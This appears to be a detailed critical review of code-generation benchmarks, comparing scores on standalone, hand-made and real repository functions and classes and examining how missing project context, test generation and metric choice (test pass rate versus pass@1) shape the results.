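| Model | CoderEval, no context | CoderEval, DyCoder | DevEval, no context | DevEval, DyCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 24.0% | 51.0% | 13.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.4% | 49.5% | 12.9% | 46.9% |
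| GPT-4o-mini | 20.8% | 40.4% | 5.2% | 28.4% |

Without context, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored only 3 points higher on CoderEval than ChatGPT's 21.1% in 2023, although it is a far better model. Some of the information needed to solve these tasks isn't in the prompt, and a more capable model can't do much to make up for it.

Faults in the benchmarks cause some of the failures. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran DevEval's tests on its own reference solutions, 209 of the 1,825 failed, perhaps because DevEval doesn't come with a standard environment for running the code. They counted those tasks as failures for every model, so the highest possible score was 88.5%. Excluding them raises DeepSeek's score from 47.3% to 53.4%. *RepoScope* (2025), which describes another system for finding context, used only 207 of CoderEval's 230 Python tasks because the others had incorrect file paths.

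None of these three models was among the leaders in 2026. DyCoder searches a repository somewhat like an agent, but it writes the function once and can't run the tests or fix its mistakes. The scores are probably well below what the best agents of late 2026 could achieve.

### Reweighting a score to match real projects

The 73.8% figure suggests a simple correction to scores on standalone functions. Suppose a model solves 90% of standalone functions and 40% of non-standalone ones (both figures are invented). With DevEval's mix, its overall score would be

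0.262 × 90 + 0.738 × 40 = 53%

This estimates how many functions the model would get right if someone deleted functions at random from the 500 projects and asked it to rewrite them one at a time. It is a better guess than 90%, but it relies on some doubtful assumptions.

Standalone functions in real projects can be much harder than the ones in HumanEval. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of HumanEval but only about a third of DevEval's standalone functions. If the two sets were equally easy, combining its HumanEval score with its 11.0% on DevEval's non-standalone functions would predict 31% on DevEval overall. Its actual score without context was 17.4%.

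The share of standalone functions also varies between projects. The invented model would score 65% on a mathematics library where half of the functions were standalone, but 45% on a web application where only a tenth were. The 500 projects are popular public packages, and the share in a company's private code could be higher or lower.

Finally, the calculation gives every function the same weight. In the invoice program, a mistake in `add_tax` would make every bill wrong, while a mistake in a function that prints a message for the programmers would hardly matter. `add_tax` is standalone, so the important functions aren't necessarily the ones with dependencies. Programmers also don't ask for functions at random. They may give a model the routine ones and write the difficult ones themselves. If they do, the model would do better than the formula predicts.

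### What else could lower the scores

Non-standalone functions might be harder for reasons unrelated to dependencies. They could be longer, or have vaguer descriptions or stricter tests.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding tests, at all six levels, wherever a project's own tests didn't exercise every branch of a function. They also had 13 engineers write new descriptions. With the new descriptions, ChatGPT's score rose from 21.1% to 26.6% in Python but fell from 35.4% to 27.0% in Java. Wording clearly affects scores, but these changes are much smaller than the gaps between standalone and non-standalone functions, which were 20 points in Python and 45 in Java.

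The two groups were not matched for length. The Python tasks average 32 lines, compared with 7.8 for HumanEval, so length could partly explain the gap in Python. It is less likely to explain the larger gap in Java, where tasks average only 10.2 lines.

DevEval provides a better control. Its 13 annotators spent about 674 hours writing new descriptions for every task, and the researchers checked that the tests accepted the reference solution and rejected incorrect code. More importantly, GPT-4 attempted the same functions with and without the rest of the file, so their length, descriptions and tests were identical. It scored about 24 points lower on non-standalone functions than on standalone ones without the file, but the gap disappeared when it had the file. On the first version of DevEval, GPT-3.5's gap was 27 points without the code above the function and 10 points with it.

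This is good evidence that missing project code causes most of the difference between the two kinds of function. Some of the improvement may have come from other code in the file, such as a similar function the model could copy. And even when Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the code above the missing function and the code of every dependency in the reference solution, it solved only 44.8% of the tasks.

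Dependencies explain much less of the difference between DevEval and HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 88% on HumanEval and, without context, 11% on DevEval's non-standalone functions. Its score was already about 54 points lower on DevEval's standalone functions, which don't depend on project code, and fell another 24 points on the non-standalone ones.

Results were similar on the third benchmark, REPOCOD. In *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 980 Python functions from 11 popular projects and asked ten models to write each in full. GPT-4o did best, solving 27.35% when a search program added relevant code from the repository to its prompt. DeepSeek-V2.5 solved 27.04% with the current file in its prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19.80%. These models are all from 2024, and the benchmark's leaderboard lists none newer.

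According to the REPOCOD website, Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, just over 58% of the benchmark's tasks need code from elsewhere in the file or repository. The other 42% or so are self-contained. GPT-4o solved 27.35% of all the tasks. Even if every task it solved was self-contained, it solved at most about two thirds of the self-contained ones, compared with about 90% of the tasks in HumanEval. It presumably solved some tasks with dependencies too, which would make its success rate on the self-contained ones lower still.

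REPOCOD's functions are more complicated than HumanEval's, and its tests are more thorough. The functions have an average cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code, of 9.0, compared with the 3.6 that the CoderEval paper gives for HumanEval. Each REPOCOD task has about 314 tests written by the project's developers, while HumanEval has 7.7 per task. The EvalPlus experiments showed that extra tests can lower a score even when the tasks stay the same. A model also has more chances to make a mistake in a long function with many branches, whether or not the function calls anything else in the project.

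All three benchmarks use public code, so contamination could instead inflate their scores. Li and colleagues compared projects released before and after the models and found an average difference of only 0.36 points. This check may not be very sensitive, because they probably dated each project by its latest version, so much of the "unseen" code could be years old.

Treating standalone functions as self-contained tasks is also a problem, because even when a function uses nothing from its project, the project still uses the function. In *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 800 Python repositories and found that at least one other function called nearly every function, with an average of about five callers per function.

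They give the example of a function that loads a user's settings from a file. One caller might need only the contents of the file. Another might build a web page from the result and expect a list of features, even for users whose file doesn't have one. The function's name and inputs are the same in both projects, but a version that only reads the file could be correct in the first and break the page in the second. This probably helps explain why GPT-4 did better on DevEval's standalone functions when it could see the rest of the source file, even though those functions didn't call anything in it.

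## Hand-made classes against real classes: ClassEval and RealClassEval

Rahman and colleagues tested seven models on writing whole classes, instead of the single functions used in benchmarks such as DevEval. They gave each model classes that researchers had written for the ClassEval benchmark and classes from working software, a set they named RealClassEval. The models passed 84–89% of the tests on ClassEval and 25–34% on RealClassEval.

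The 2025 version of the paper attributes the drop mainly to the tests for the real classes, which are more complicated and rely on outside code. A 2026 revision keeps the numbers but explains them more cautiously, acknowledging that some of the drop probably came from hiding the rest of each project from the models. The size of that share matters because a model that fails only for lack of context may need access to the project rather than better programming ability.

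### The two sets of classes

ClassEval consists of 100 Python classes, including a vending machine, a music player and a game of Minesweeper. The average class has 46 lines, five methods (functions that belong to a class) and 33.1 tests. The benchmark took about 500 person-hours to build (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*).

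For each task, the model gets a skeleton of the class and has to fill it in. If `Invoice` were a ClassEval task, the skeleton would look roughly like this:

```python
class Invoice:
    """A list of prices, with a method to add them up."""
    def __init__(self, prices):
        self.prices = prices
        self.rate = 0.20

    def total(self):
        """Return the sum of the prices, with tax.
        >>> Invoice([100]).total()
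        120.0
        """
```

ClassEval includes the full constructor, `__init__`, the method that sets up a new object. This gives the model the names of the two attributes every invoice will have, `prices` and `rate`. The description of `total` also includes an example of the right answer.

RealClassEval has 400 classes from projects on GitHub. A program stripped each one down to a skeleton, keeping the name of the class, the first line of each method and the docstrings. The same class would come out like this:

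```python
class Invoice:
    """A list of prices, with a method to add them up."""
    def __init__(self, prices):
        pass

    def total(self):
        """Return the sum of the prices, with tax."""
        pass
```

The constructor is now empty, so the model has to make up names for the data that the class stores, which may differ from the original names.

Half of the real classes come from projects in CodeSearchNet, an older public collection of code that the developers of several models have used for training. The other half come from repositories created after 31 March 2025, which is after the training data of the models in the study ends. In both halves, the researchers kept only projects with a suitable licence, at least 10 stars and 50 commits (saved changes), and signs of being proper software instead of a tutorial or an abandoned experiment. This reduced the newer pool from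 91,048 repositories to 1,735. They then drew 200 classes at random from each half after removing any that would be complicated to run, so the hardest real classes are probably missing.

### One prompt, one attempt

The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS (a small open model from OpenAI), Codestral, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Coder, in versions released between September 2024 and August 2025. The prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer and contained the class skeleton and an instruction to implement it without explaining the code. The model wrote the whole class in one pass and couldn't open other files, run its code or try again.

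The researchers didn't know the 400 projects well enough to write tests by hand, so they used Pynguin, a program that generates unit tests for Python. Pynguin takes existing code and its dependencies and tries many sequences of calls to the code. It treats each branch as a separate goal, and keeps changing and recombining the most promising sequences to reach as many branches as possible. It then records what the code did and turns that into tests.

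In RealClassEval, an answer is therefore correct if it does what the original did. Suppose a method looks up a customer, and the original returns `None` if it can't find one. A model's version might return an empty list instead. If the docstring doesn't mention this case, both versions are reasonable, but only the one that returns `None` passes.

### How large the gap is

These are the percentage-point gaps between each model's scores on ClassEval and on the real classes. The first two columns of figures pool all the tests, and the last two average the pass rates of individual classes.

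| Model | Older classes, pooled | Newer classes, pooled | Older classes, averaged | Newer classes, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 51.8 | 57.4 | 46.9 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 62.2 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.4 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 52.9 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 44.0 |

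Only the gaps calculated by pooling all the tests fit the headline figures of 84–89% and 25–34%. Pooling gives a class with ten tests five times as much weight as a class with two. Averaging by class makes the gap somewhat smaller for most models, but it is still at least 44 points.

The models also did about equally badly on the real classes. The best and worst scores are only 9 points apart, although the models range from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5, OpenAI's best when it came out. A much better model should do much better on hard programming tasks, as Claude Opus 5.5 does on DeepSWE. When it doesn't, as on CoderEval without context, the obstacle may be something that programming skill can't overcome, such as missing information or a test that demands an arbitrary detail.

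Six of the seven models showed no significant difference between the older and newer classes, and GPT-OSS did about 9 points better on the newer ones, by the averaged measure. Models that had memorised public code should have done better on the older classes, so the 2025 version concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the failures on real code. The revision calls the result only suggestive. CodeSearchNet stores functions separately, so a model trained on it might never have seen the classes whole, and new repositories can contain copies of old code.

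ClassEval has been online since 2023, before any of these models came out, so leaked answers could have raised the models' scores on it. Comparing old real classes with new ones can't reveal whether that happened.

### Test pass rate and pass@1

The 84–89% figure is the test pass rate, not the share of classes that the models got right. A class that passes 29 of its 33 tests scores 88%, which is typical for ClassEval, but it has at least one bug, so it scores zero under pass@1.

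By that stricter measure, ClassEval is far from solved. When Shafin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for each class in one pass, it got 75% of the methods right but only 46% of the classes. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% for DeepSeek-V3 and 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Versions of both models were among the seven that Rahman and colleagues tested, and they passed at least 84% of the tests. The 84–89% therefore doesn't show, when compared with a pass@1 of 90% on HumanEval, that models write classes almost as well as functions.

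How far the two measures diverge depends on the number of tests. If every test had an independent 88% chance of passing, a class with 33 tests would pass all of them 0.88³³ = 1.5% of the time. A class with four tests would pass all of them 0.88⁴ = 60% of the time. (Real failures cluster, because a bad class tends to fail many tests at once, which is why the true figure for ClassEval is about 45% and not 1.5%.)

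RealClassEval has far fewer tests per class than ClassEval; one calculation in its paper assumes an average of three or four. Switching from test pass rate to pass@1 would therefore probably lower ClassEval scores much more than RealClassEval scores.

The gap in pass@1, the share of classes that pass every test, could be much smaller than 50 points. DeepSeek-V3 would score about 45% on ClassEval, not 85%. For the real classes, pass@1 can't exceed the average pass rate per class, which is roughly 25–45% judging by the published gaps. It could be well below that, so a large gap is still possible.

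### Which tests graded ClassEval

A fair comparison would grade both sets of classes with the same kind of test, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it did so. One passage in the revision says that Pynguin generated all the test suites, and another says that Pynguin reached 93.2% of the branches in ClassEval. But the description of the method mentions Pynguin only for the 400 real classes.

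The researchers probably graded ClassEval with its own tests. In the sample of tests they read, those for ClassEval simply checked that a result equals some number or dictionary, while those for the real classes included complicated checks on type metadata, such as the full internal name of an object's type. Test generators like Pynguin routinely write such metadata checks, and people seldom do. If Pynguin had written both sets, both would presumably contain them. The revision also compares its 93.2% with the 98.2% that ClassEval reported, and attributes the difference to third-party packages that were missing when the tests ran. That comparison makes most sense if the tests were the same.

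The published error percentages work out to exactly 2,057 failed ClassEval tests across the seven models. At pass rates of 84–88%, that means each model's code was run on about 18–25 tests per class, not 33. Perhaps some of the original tests wouldn't run without the missing packages.

If this reading is right, the difference between the two sets of tests favours ClassEval. Its makers wrote each class's description, solution and tests to go together. Pynguin worked from the code alone, so its tests were not guaranteed to match the docstrings. In a manual check of 78 cases, the researchers found that 88.5% of Pynguin's tests used explicit assertions rather than only checking that the code ran without crashing. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the assertions capture what the original programmers intended.

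ClassEval's tests and descriptions have faults too, and Liang, Ying and colleagues compiled a long list of them. In one task, the test for the area of a sphere calls the method for the area of a circle. Some tests depend on the current time, and others leave files behind that can interfere with later tests. Some descriptions omit conditions that a model needs to write a correct answer.

They repaired all 100 tasks and ran eight models on both versions. In a single pass, the share of fully correct classes rose by 8 points on average. Half of that gain came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which went from 25% to 57%. The other seven gained about 5 points on average, and DeepSeek-V3 gained only 2. The repairs added detail to many descriptions, so they may also have made some of the tasks easier. Most of these faults lower scores, so they can't explain why models do so much better on ClassEval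 than on real classes.

### What the errors look like

Python reports an error by type, and Rahman and colleagues counted how often each type occurred across all the failed tests. Four types matter here, and each line below would cause one of them in the invoice program.

```python
assert add_tax(100, 0.20) == 120   # AssertionError, if add_tax returns 100.2
invoice.prices                     # AttributeError, if the invoice has no "prices"
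add_tax("100", 0.20)               # TypeError, because "100" is text, not a number
convert(100)                       # NameError, if nothing has the name "convert"
```

An AssertionError means that the code ran and gave the wrong answer. The other three mean that it crashed on the way. The models failed in very different ways on the two sets:

| Error | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
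|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All others | 9.3% | 23.0% | 12.7% |

None of the failures were syntax errors. Shafin and colleagues, who graded their models with ClassEval's own tests, also found that AssertionError was the most common error for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

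The researchers read the table as evidence that ClassEval tests logic, while real code requires a deeper grasp of objects and types, which models lack. That may be partly true, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. A test stops at the first error, so one that crashes with an AttributeError never reaches its assertion. The models' logic could be just as faulty on the real classes as on the hand-made ones, or more so, without showing up in these counts. A single mistake can also count many times. If a constructor stores its data under an unexpected name, every test that looks for that data will fail.

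AttributeErrors have at least two possible causes. The model may make a programming mistake, such as writing `self.prices` in the constructor and `self.price` in `total`, which breaks the class. Or it may choose a different attribute name from the original class. If it stores the prices as `self.items` and uses that name throughout, the class works, but a test written from the original crashes when it tries to read `invoice.prices`.

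On ClassEval, the model rarely has to guess attribute names, because the skeleton includes the constructor, where it can see them. RealClassEval leaves out the constructor's contents. That difference alone could explain why AttributeErrors rise from 2% of all failures on ClassEval to almost half on RealClassEval, but so could models being bad at handling real objects. The published counts don't separate the two explanations.

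NameErrors are very rare on the real classes, even though the models couldn't see which names existed there. The paper suggests that the surrounding project code helped the models get names right, but the models never saw that code. Most tests may have crashed for another reason before reaching a NameError.

### Missing ability or missing information

The example of a real class that runs through the paper is `SubdomainMiddleware`. It was written for Django, a popular framework for building websites. Middleware is code that Django runs on every request before the site responds. This class works out which subdomain a visitor asked for. If the site's domain is example.com and someone requests a page from shop.example.com, it attaches the word "shop" to the request so that the rest of the site can use it. In simplified form:

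```python
class SubdomainMiddleware:
    def get_domain_for_request(self, request):
        return get_domain()

    def process_request(self, request):
        domain = self.get_domain_for_request(request)
        host = request.get_host()
        request.subdomain = None
        if host.endswith("." + domain):
            request.subdomain = host.removesuffix("." + domain)
        elif host != domain:
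            logger.warning("Unknown domain")
```

The skeleton names the two methods and describes each in a sentence. That is nearly enough to implement the second method, which, according to its docstring, adds a `subdomain` attribute to the request. A competent programmer who knows Django could work out how.

The first method is a single line, but a model can't infer it from the skeleton because it calls `get_domain`, a function defined elsewhere in the project that doesn't appear in the skeleton. The docstring describes the method only as returning the domain used to identify the subdomain. A model could guess that the method should get the current site's domain from Django or read the domain from the project's settings, and either would be right in some projects. It could also return the host from the request, but then the class would treat shop.example.com as the whole domain and never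 find a subdomain.

A human programmer with only this skeleton would be stuck too, but one who could open the file would see where `get_domain` comes from and finish the method in a few seconds. Failing at `get_domain_for_request` therefore shows missing information, while failing at `process_request` with a working `get_domain_for_request` would show missing ability. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because `process_request` calls the other method and a wrong guess about the domain makes even a correct `process_request` fail.

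Classes like this are probably common. DevEval found that most of the functions it counted used other code from their project, and that more than half of those dependencies were outside the function's own class, so a class skeleton wouldn't show them. A class with several methods is more likely than a single function to have at least one such dependency.

On DevEval, GPT-4's disadvantage on such functions disappeared once it was given the rest of the file. Rahman and colleagues did not run this comparison. In their revision, they say they left out the context deliberately to measure the ability to write a class separately from the ability to find information. They concede that part of the gap "likely reflects the absence of contextual information" and not just poor reasoning about objects, and they suggest treating the results as a lower bound.

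This conflicts with the revision's argument elsewhere, which still holds that if models get only 25–34% on isolated classes, even perfect access to context couldn't overcome the limitation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 25–34% was measured without context and can't show how models would score with it. On RepoClassBench, another benchmark of real classes, tools that looked things up in the repository raised scores considerably.

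### Adding documentation and examples

Two further experiments changed what the models could see, though neither showed them the rest of the project. In the first, the models got each skeleton with all its docstrings, a random selection of them, or none. Full documentation beat no documentation by 0.4–3.1 points, depending on the model and the set of classes, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Only two of the comparisons with partial documentation were significant. In 87% of cases, removing every docstring did not change the result.

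This is odd if the tests measure whether a class matches its description, because deleting the description should then hurt performance. Perhaps the method names already convey most of the information in the docstrings. But the result also fits the idea that many failures come from details that no docstring contains. For example, even a very clear docstring for `get_domain_for_request` wouldn't help anyone find `get_domain`.

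The second experiment used retrieval. For each newer class, a program found the two older classes with the most similar skeletons and added their full code to the prompt. When the documentation was incomplete, this raised the pass rate by 4–7 points for five of the seven models, while GPT-5 did slightly worse with the examples. With full documentation, the average gain was only 1.6 points.

The researchers conclude that examples help most when documentation is incomplete, but the evidence for this is weak. The average gain was 4.3 points with partial documentation and 3.6 points with none. In the revision, they acknowledge that the study was often too small to detect gains of this size, and they stress that the results apply to this search method, not to retrieval in general.

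That caution is warranted because the examples came from other projects. They could show a model how people usually write Django middleware, but not `get_domain`. Across the three models whose errors changed most, AttributeErrors fell from 639 to 579, but ImportErrors, which occur when code tries to import a package or name that isn't available, rose from 2 to 7. The models had apparently copied lines from the examples that made sense only in their original projects.

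### Complexity, coupling and coverage

The 2025 version concludes that complexity explains only a minor part of the gap. To test whether real classes are harder because they are longer or more complicated than made-up ones, it fits a statistical model that predicts the pass rate from the class's dataset, the number of tests and four measures of the code: length, number of methods, cyclomatic complexity and coupling (how much the class uses other classes). The dataset had by far the largest coefficient in magnitude, at −1.06, compared with 0.043 for cyclomatic complexity and −0.002 for length.

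The control has a serious weakness because its four measures describe the code that the language models wrote, not the original code. A model with no information about `get_domain` will write a `SubdomainMiddleware` that doesn't use it, and that class will look less coupled to the rest of the project than the original. The measure of coupling therefore misses the dependencies that the model had no information about, so the control can't rule them out as the cause of the failures.

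Comparing the sizes of the coefficients is also misleading, because −1.06 is the effect of switching datasets, while 0.043 is the effect of a single unit of complexity. A class with ten more paths through it would differ by 0.43. The positive sign is also surprising, because it means that more complex code was associated with higher pass rates. The dataset effect would probably remain in a better analysis, but it combines everything that differs between the two sets, including the skeletons, the tests and the missing project code.

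Test coverage doesn't explain the gap. The tests reached 93.2% of the branches in ClassEval but only 58.7% of those in RealClassEval. Mistakes in the other 41% would go unnoticed, which would make the models look better on real classes than they are. The revision warns that both figures may be too low because of the missing packages. It also doesn't measure how many deliberately planted bugs the tests would catch, which would be a more direct check of their quality than coverage, since a test can run a line of code without detecting that the result is wrong.

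### ClassEval-Pro: low scores on made-up classes

A low score doesn't show that a benchmark is realistic, and *ClassEval-Pro* shows why. Chen, Xie and colleagues released this benchmark of 300 tasks in April 2026. They started from recent code on GitHub, but kept only classes that use nothing beyond Python's standard library. A language model then merged these classes, usually from different fields, into larger ones. One example combines a tool for building database queries with a player's inventory from a game.

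Language models also wrote the tests and the reference solutions. Three models judged whether the tests matched each skeleton, and a task was kept only if its solution passed every test and the tests covered at least 90% of the lines. The resulting classes are long, averaging about 118 lines and nine methods, but they are self-contained, and most would be of little use in a working project.

In one pass, the best model, Qwen3-480B, got 45.6% of the classes right, and GPT-5.1 got 27.9%. The highest score under any strategy was 48.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it wrote the main methods before the helper methods they call. These tasks don't require models to guess at project functions or use unfamiliar frameworks. The scores are low because the classes are long and pass@1 requires every part of a class to be right. Qwen3-480B wrote 84.2% of the individual methods correctly.

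GPT-5.1's 27.9% is within the 25–34% range for real classes, but one figure counts whole classes and the other counts tests. A reader who saw only these numbers might think the benchmarks were equally realistic.

ClassEval-Pro may not be much harder than the original ClassEval, although its tasks are more than twice as long. Liang, Ying and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder-480B, apparently the same model tested on ClassEval-Pro, got 47% of ClassEval's classes right in one pass before the repairs and 55% after them. The score before the repairs is within 2 points of the ClassEval-Pro score. The two studies used different settings and tests, so the comparison is rough.

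The failures in ClassEval-Pro also show that missing information isn't the only cause of errors. Chen, Xie and colleagues examined 500 classes that were partly right, and attributed 56% of the failures to faulty logic and 38% to broken links within the class, such as missing fields or altered method signatures. In one class, the constructor stored a value as `_session_id` but a later method looked for `session_id`, causing an AttributeError. Everything the model needed was in its own code, though it had written the parts of the class separately, which makes such mistakes more likely. Some of the AttributeErrors on RealClassEval are presumably similar mistakes, and giving the model the whole repository wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

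### Should organisations expect 25–34%?

Rahman and colleagues advise organisations that use language models to write classes to expect pass rates of 25–34%, rather than the 84–89% that ClassEval suggests. The revision repeats this advice despite its new caveats about context.

The first problem with using the 25–34% figure as a forecast is that it measures the share of tests passed. A manager who hears it will probably think that about three in ten classes will work.

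The set-up also differs from how most programmers use these tools, because it gives the model an empty skeleton, hides the rest of the project and accepts the first answer. A coding agent of late 2026 can open the file that contains `SubdomainMiddleware`, find `get_domain`, run the existing tests and fix what fails. The seven models could do none of this, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

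This doesn't mean organisations should expect better results. RealClassEval leaves out classes that are complicated to run, and its tests miss about two fifths of the branches. Both would make the scores too high. All its code is public Python, so a company with a large private codebase in Java might get quite different results. The researchers expect that statically typed languages, which check types before a program runs, would produce a different mix of errors.

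Their other advice, to review and test everything a model writes, is sound, but the ClassEval results already support it without the 25–34% figure. DeepSeek-V3 got more than half of ClassEval's small, hand-made classes wrong, even though each came with a full constructor and worked examples.

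## Supplying the surrounding code: RepoClassBench, RealBench and PolyCodeEval

If missing project code causes much of the gap between scores on hand-made and real classes, scores should rise when models can see the project. In experiments on three benchmarks, one from 2024 and two from 2026, they usually do, sometimes by more than 70 points. The gain depends on the programming language, the model and how the model gets the code. The three benchmarks don't include self-contained tasks for comparison, so their results can't show what fraction of the gap closes.

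### Pasting, retrieving and searching

`SubdomainMiddleware`, the Django class from RealClassEval, calls `get_domain`, a function defined elsewhere in its project. Researchers have three common ways to show a model such a function, and papers often call all of them "context".

One way to supply the surrounding code is to paste it into the prompt by a fixed rule, such as "include the rest of the file", as DevEval did. The model can't retrieve anything else, so if `get_domain` is in another file, the prompt won't include it.

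With automatic retrieval, a program searches the repository and adds to the prompt whatever looks relevant. The model doesn't have to search, but the program may miss code the model needs, as the text search on DevEval missed `normpath`.

A coding agent does its own searching and gets feedback from running its code. If it beats a single prompt, either could be the reason. It can also fail in ways a single prompt can't, for instance by running out of time.

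### RepoClassBench

Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced RepoClassBench in *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository*. The benchmark has 130 Java and 97 Python classes, from ten repositories in each language. A revision added 60 C# classes from a single project. The researchers kept only classes that use code from elsewhere in the repository and are covered by the project's own tests. The average Java class has about three methods and five tests, while the average Python class has nine methods and 43 tests.

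For each task, RepoClassBench deletes a class and its imports from the repository. The model gets an English description and has to write the whole class, including the imports. A program then puts the class back into the project and runs the project's tests. GPT-4 wrote two descriptions of each class, a detailed one from the full code and a sketchy one without seeing the method bodies.

Some of the Python projects, such as scikit-learn, are old enough that the models may have memorised them. The researchers changed the capitalisation of most names in those projects, so that `encode` became `eNcoDe`. This makes memorised code less useful, but it also makes the code unlike what programmers normally write.

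Deshpande and colleagues also built a system for these tasks, Retrieve-Repotools-Reflect (RRR), which works as follows:

1. A search adds the five snippets most similar to the description to the prompt, and the model writes a first draft.
2. A program inserts the draft into the repository, compiles it if the language requires that, runs the tests and returns any errors.
3. The model chooses tools to look things up. One suggests which file to import a name from. Others list the members of a class, show a method's inputs or full code, or search the repository for code that matches a question.
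4. The model writes a note on what went wrong and how to fix it.
5. The model writes a new draft, with the errors, the tool results and the note in its prompt. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the class passes every test or the model has made five attempts.

One Java task needed two lists of field names from the `Schema` class. The model, working from a sketchy description, called `getRowKey` and `getSortKey`, which don't exist. After the compiler rejected them, the model looked up the members of `Schema` and corrected its code. RepoCoder, an automatic retrieval system that searches first with the description and then with the model's draft, failed on all five attempts.

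These are GPT-4's pass@1 scores with the detailed descriptions:

| Method | Sees project code | Sees errors | Java | C# | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | No | No | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Reflexion | No | Yes | 18.6% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Simple retrieval | Yes | No | 14.2% | 1.7% | 17.0% |
| RepoCoder | Yes | No | 54.7% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| RRR | Yes | Yes | 77.6% | 33.1% | 29.4% |

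The scores in the top row are close to zero because the model had to guess the names used in the project's code. In the paper's first version, which used GPT-3.5 for Java, only 2.3% of the classes written from the description alone compiled, so tests could not check the logic of the rest. Every class in the benchmark depends on other project code, so it also shows a larger effect of context than a random sample of classes would.

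RRR receives the results of the same tests that grade it, so the tests aren't hidden. This seems to matter little when the task descriptions are detailed. GPT-3.5 solved 56% of the detailed Java tasks when it got only compiler errors, and 55% when it also got test results. On the sketchy descriptions, its score fell by about 7 points without the test results.

Much of RepoCoder's success came from finding classes similar to the target. Real projects often contain several near-copies of a class, and a model can adapt one without identifying the code's dependencies. After classes closely related to the target were removed from the Java projects, RepoCoder's score with GPT-3.5 fell from 41% to 24%. The score of RRR, which can look up dependencies directly, fell only from 55% to 47%.

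### Whether context leaves a bottleneck

Rahman and colleagues interpret RepoClassBench differently. They give its baseline scores for Python as 24–34%, about the same as the 25–34% that the models they tested scored on RealClassEval without any project code. They argue that if rich descriptions and repository context lead to the same score as a bare skeleton, models must be struggling with the implementation itself. In their view, RRR's tools help models work around this difficulty but don't remove it. In their revision, they call the match "suggestive rather than conclusive" but keep the argument.

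The figures they cite don't match the RepoClassBench results. The Python baselines in the table above range from 1.2% to 23.5%, and the lowest comes from a prompt with no project code.

Rahman and colleagues also credit RRR with gains of 40–54 points, without naming the baseline. The closest match is in the first version's Java results, where RRR beat the three weakest baselines by 40–53 points. The range also resembles two scores in that version, 40.8% for RepoCoder and 54.6% for RRR, which are only 14 points apart. Neither set of results covers Python, the only language in RealClassEval. On the detailed Python tasks with GPT-4, RRR gained 28 points over the description alone and 6 points over RepoCoder.

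The two studies also use different metrics and tests. RealClassEval's 25–34% is a test pass rate on tests that a program generated from the original code. RepoClassBench's main scores are pass@1 on tests that the projects' developers wrote. Deshpande and colleagues also report that GPT-4 passed 3.1% of the Python tests from the description alone and 35.7% with RRR. Without repository context, the test pass rates are therefore far apart, at about 3% on RepoClassBench and 25–34% on RealClassEval. This comparison is rough, because RealClassEval supplies a skeleton and includes classes with few dependencies.

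Results for different models on the same RepoClassBench tasks are more informative. These are for Java with the detailed descriptions:

| Model | Description only | RepoCoder | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.5% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 2.3% | 44.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5% | 40.8% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.6% | 31.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.2% | 54.7% | 77.6% |

Without project code, all five models score within a point of each other, although GPT-4 was far more capable than Phi-3-mini, a model small enough to run on a phone. RealClassEval's seven models also scored close together. With RRR, the five models' scores range from 19% to 78%. But project code doesn't make up for a weak model, since Phi-3-mini still failed about four tasks in five.

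Rahman and colleagues do have a point about the remaining failures. Deshpande and colleagues examined a sample of 20 failed Java tasks and found that RRR's tools could have supplied the necessary information in every case. When the tasks used detailed descriptions, they attributed 70% of the failures to faulty reasoning and the rest to ambiguity in the description. Test performance also tended to be lower for longer classes (correlation −0.66). Even with RRR, GPT-4 failed 71% of the Python classes, which are more than twice as long as the Java ones.

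The odd capital letters may also have lowered the Python scores. On Litestar, a project too new to need renaming, GPT-4 with RRR solved 44.7% of the tasks, compared with 29.4% across all the Python projects. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that Litestar's smaller classes are one reason for the higher score.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to separate the two explanations in their own data by splitting the classes by coupling. The gap between ClassEval and the real classes was nearly as large among classes with little coupling as among those with a lot. However, they seem to have measured coupling in the models' code instead of the original code, as in their main analysis, which weakens both results. They acknowledge that the split can't rule out missing context as a cause, because no model was given that context.

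### RealBench: a design instead of code

RealBench gives the model a detailed plan of a project but none of its code. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that programmers in large companies often work from a design rather than a bare request. They collected 61 Python repositories created after November 2024 and asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to write each one in full.

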